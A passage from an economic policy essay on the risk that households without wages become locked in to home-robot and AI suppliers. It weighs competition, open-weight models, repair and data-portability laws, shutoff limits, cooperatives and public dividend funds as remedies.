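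Farm machinery owners had trouble with a company that was doing well. Deere & Company, which makes John Deere tractors, produces the only software that can carry out every electronic repair on its machines. The FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, and five states sued Deere in January 2025, alleging that it gave this software only to its authorised dealers and that farmers paid more and waited longer for repairs as a result. Some repairs need the software even when the mechanical work is simple. A new electronic part has to be paired with the tractor, and a machine that shuts down over an emissions fault may need software to restart it. A family could have the same trouble with a home robot if its maker restricted the repair software, even if AI could explain which part to replace.

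### Why competition might prevent this

Robot prices are falling quickly. Unitree's average selling price fell from about 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 167,000 in the first nine months of 2025, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). Unitree's cheapest two-armed humanoid now costs $3,968, and its rival Noetix sells a small one for about $1,500. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in promoting Chinese industry, but the Unitree figures come from the company's prospectus. Unitree also says it makes more than 90% of its core components itself, so it relies little on the few makers of precision gears.

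These cheap robots cannot yet run a home, but they show that many companies can make a humanoid body, which should limit what any one of them can charge. If the rival's robot in the lock-in example rented for $200 instead of $499, the first company could charge only $283. But competition limits lock-in only where households can buy the cheaper robot, and the FCC's rule will keep many new Chinese models out of the United States.

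AI models offer households a stronger way to avoid this dependence. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the developer cannot withdraw a copy that a family already has. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

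Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and Alibaba's Qwen. If their developers stopped releasing new models, they could not prevent people from using the old ones.

The largest open-weight models are too big for a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card for home computers, has 32 gigabytes of memory and launched at $1,999 in 2025, though shops have often charged more. Storing Kimi K3 would take about 44 of these cards, which would cost about $88,000 at the launch price. Slower memory would be cheaper but would still cost thousands of dollars.

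A model with 35 billion parameters takes up about 18 gigabytes, so it fits on one graphics card. Alibaba released such a model, from its Qwen 3.5 family, in February 2026. In a comparison by Epoch AI, the version that Alibaba hosts scored 144.9 on an index that combines many tests. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score ten months earlier, in April 2025, while GPT-5.5 Pro, among the best models in April 2026, scored 159.4. An earlier Epoch AI analysis similarly found that models small enough for a home graphics card catch up with the best within a year. If that still holds, a family running its own AI in December 2026 has something close to the best hosted models of about a year earlier, which should be good enough for recipes, letters and most repair advice.

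Running a model at home costs more than subscribing to one:

| Cost per year | Own card | Card shared by ten households | Subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics card, $2,000 over five years | $400 | $40 | – |
| Electricity, two hours a day at 600 watts | $79 | $79 | – |
| Subscription | – | – | $240 |
| Total | $479 | $119 | $240 |

The table leaves out the rest of the computer, which many families already own. A family that runs its own model pays about $240 a year more to avoid relying on an AI company, and ten families that share a card pay less than they would for separate subscriptions. But in both cases they still have to buy the card, almost certainly from Nvidia or one of its few rivals.

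Households also benefit from open-weight models without running them at home. Several hosting companies, such as Fireworks and Together, sell access to models that other companies developed, so a customer can change host and keep the same model. Tunguz estimates that the median leading open-weight model costs about 15% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Lock-in therefore seems a much smaller risk for AI advice than for robots. A robot's control software has to fit its particular motors and sensors, so a family could not simply download a replacement.

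### Being paid and having to pay

Depending on a supplier is safer than depending on an employer in one respect, as long as the household could manage without the product. A household that falls out with a supplier loses a service but keeps the money it would have spent on it, whereas a worker who falls out with an employer loses income and has to find another job.

The amounts at stake are also smaller. The $1,000 a year that a locked-in family might overpay for its robot is about 1.4% of the average household's budget without wages and 2.7% of a poor household's. It could cancel more than a fifth of the $4,590 a year that an outright homeowner could save with the robot, panels, garden, workshop and AI combined, but it would not make anyone destitute, as losing a wage can. Most renters are already more exposed to their landlord than they would be to a robot company, since a 10% rise in the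 average renter's bill is $1,770 a year.

Households also lose the power to strike when they stop being workers. As customers, they have influence only through the money they spend, so a family with no income has no influence, and a robot company would lose nothing by cutting it off.

A household without wages would depend even more on whoever provided its income than on its suppliers. If the government cut a basic income of $30,000 by 10%, the household would lose $3,000 a year, three times as much as in the lock-in example. This dependence is missing from both the hope that home robots would free people from relying on others and the fear that robot companies would become the new employers.

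Relying on a robot could become riskier over time. A family that has used one for 20 years may have forgotten how to cook or mend things, and local cleaners and repair shops may have closed. Switching would then cost more than $3,000, because the family would have no alternative to the robot.

### Repair laws and easier switching

The Deere settlement that the FTC announced in July 2026 is the best recent test of a legal remedy. For ten years, Deere must offer farmers and independent repairers the same software tools and manuals its dealers get, on fair and reasonable terms. It must also share any similar new tool once more than half of its American dealers have it. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* judges the deal much stronger than earlier ones, which had changed little. One of those, a $99 million settlement with farmers in April, mainly compensated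 them for past costs, according to PBS Wisconsin.

It is too early to know whether repairs have become cheaper, because Deere is releasing the tools in stages until the end of 2026, according to the digital rights group EFF. The order covers only one company, and the phrase "fair and reasonable" leaves room for disputes about price. The case also took years of complaints from farmers, who are organised and spend heavily on machinery. Owners of a new home robot would be fewer and more scattered, so a general law that applied from the day of sale would protect them better than a similar case.

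A repair law would not have kept Moxie robots working, because they were not broken. Their owners needed software to replace Embodied's servers, and the company released it voluntarily just before closing. Governments could require robot makers to prepare such software in advance and give a copy to a third party, which would publish it if the company failed. The Moxie case suggests that this is technically possible for a simple robot, but that many owners would need help using the software.

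Two other rules would make switching cheaper. Data portability would let a family move its robot's map of the house and list of chores to another company's robot. Interoperability would let one maker's tools and batteries fit another's machine. If the two rules together cut the cost of switching from $3,000 to $1,000, the most a company could add to the monthly bill would fall from $83 to $28.

Evidence from telephones supports this reasoning. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI cut their prices for toll-free service after American customers gained the right to keep their numbers when they switched companies. However, moving a phone number is far simpler than moving a robot's knowledge of a house. Standards set too early could also hold back a technology that is still changing quickly. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given people the right to share data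 from their connected devices with other companies, but it is too new to have shown much effect on prices.

### Regulated and shared ownership

Governments regulate the prices of electricity networks because building a second set of wires to every house would be wasteful. Price regulation would suit robots and AI models poorly while several companies compete and prices are falling. A regulator would struggle to work out a fair price for a product that changes every few months. Rules that tie a company's profit to its investment, as many American electricity rules do, also encourage it to invest too much.

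Limits on utility shutoffs would be more useful to households without wages. Many American states restrict when a utility can cut off a customer who has not paid, especially in winter. If a disabled person relied on a robot to get out of bed, a similar rule could give them time to find the money or another source of help. Other customers or taxpayers would usually have to cover the unpaid bills.

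Cooperatives have a good record in electricity. In 1935 only about one American farm in ten had power, because private companies saw little profit in building lines to scattered homes. Farmers formed cooperatives, which borrowed at low interest from the federal Rural Electrification Administration. By the early 1950s about nine farms in ten had electricity. The loans were essential, so this is evidence for cooperatives with government support, not for cooperatives alone.

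Families in a robot cooperative would gain from sharing robots as well as from bargaining together. Suppose 50 families share five robots. If the maker added the full $83 a month to each robot's rent, each family would pay about $8 more a month. The cooperative could also rent from two makers, so it could credibly threaten to leave either one, and only some of the robots would stop working if one maker failed. It would still have to rent from the same few companies, and members would need to agree on who gets a robot when and who pays for damage.

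Public ownership could go further by giving households a share of the suppliers' profits. If a public fund owned part of a robot company, households would get back some of any price rise as dividends. Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend, $1,000 each in 2025, from a state fund built on oil revenue. Unlike repair laws and cooperatives, a fund that invested in AI and robot companies would give people without wages an income to spend. However, a government that owned part of these companies might be slower to regulate them, and it could cut the dividend, as Alaska has done several times.
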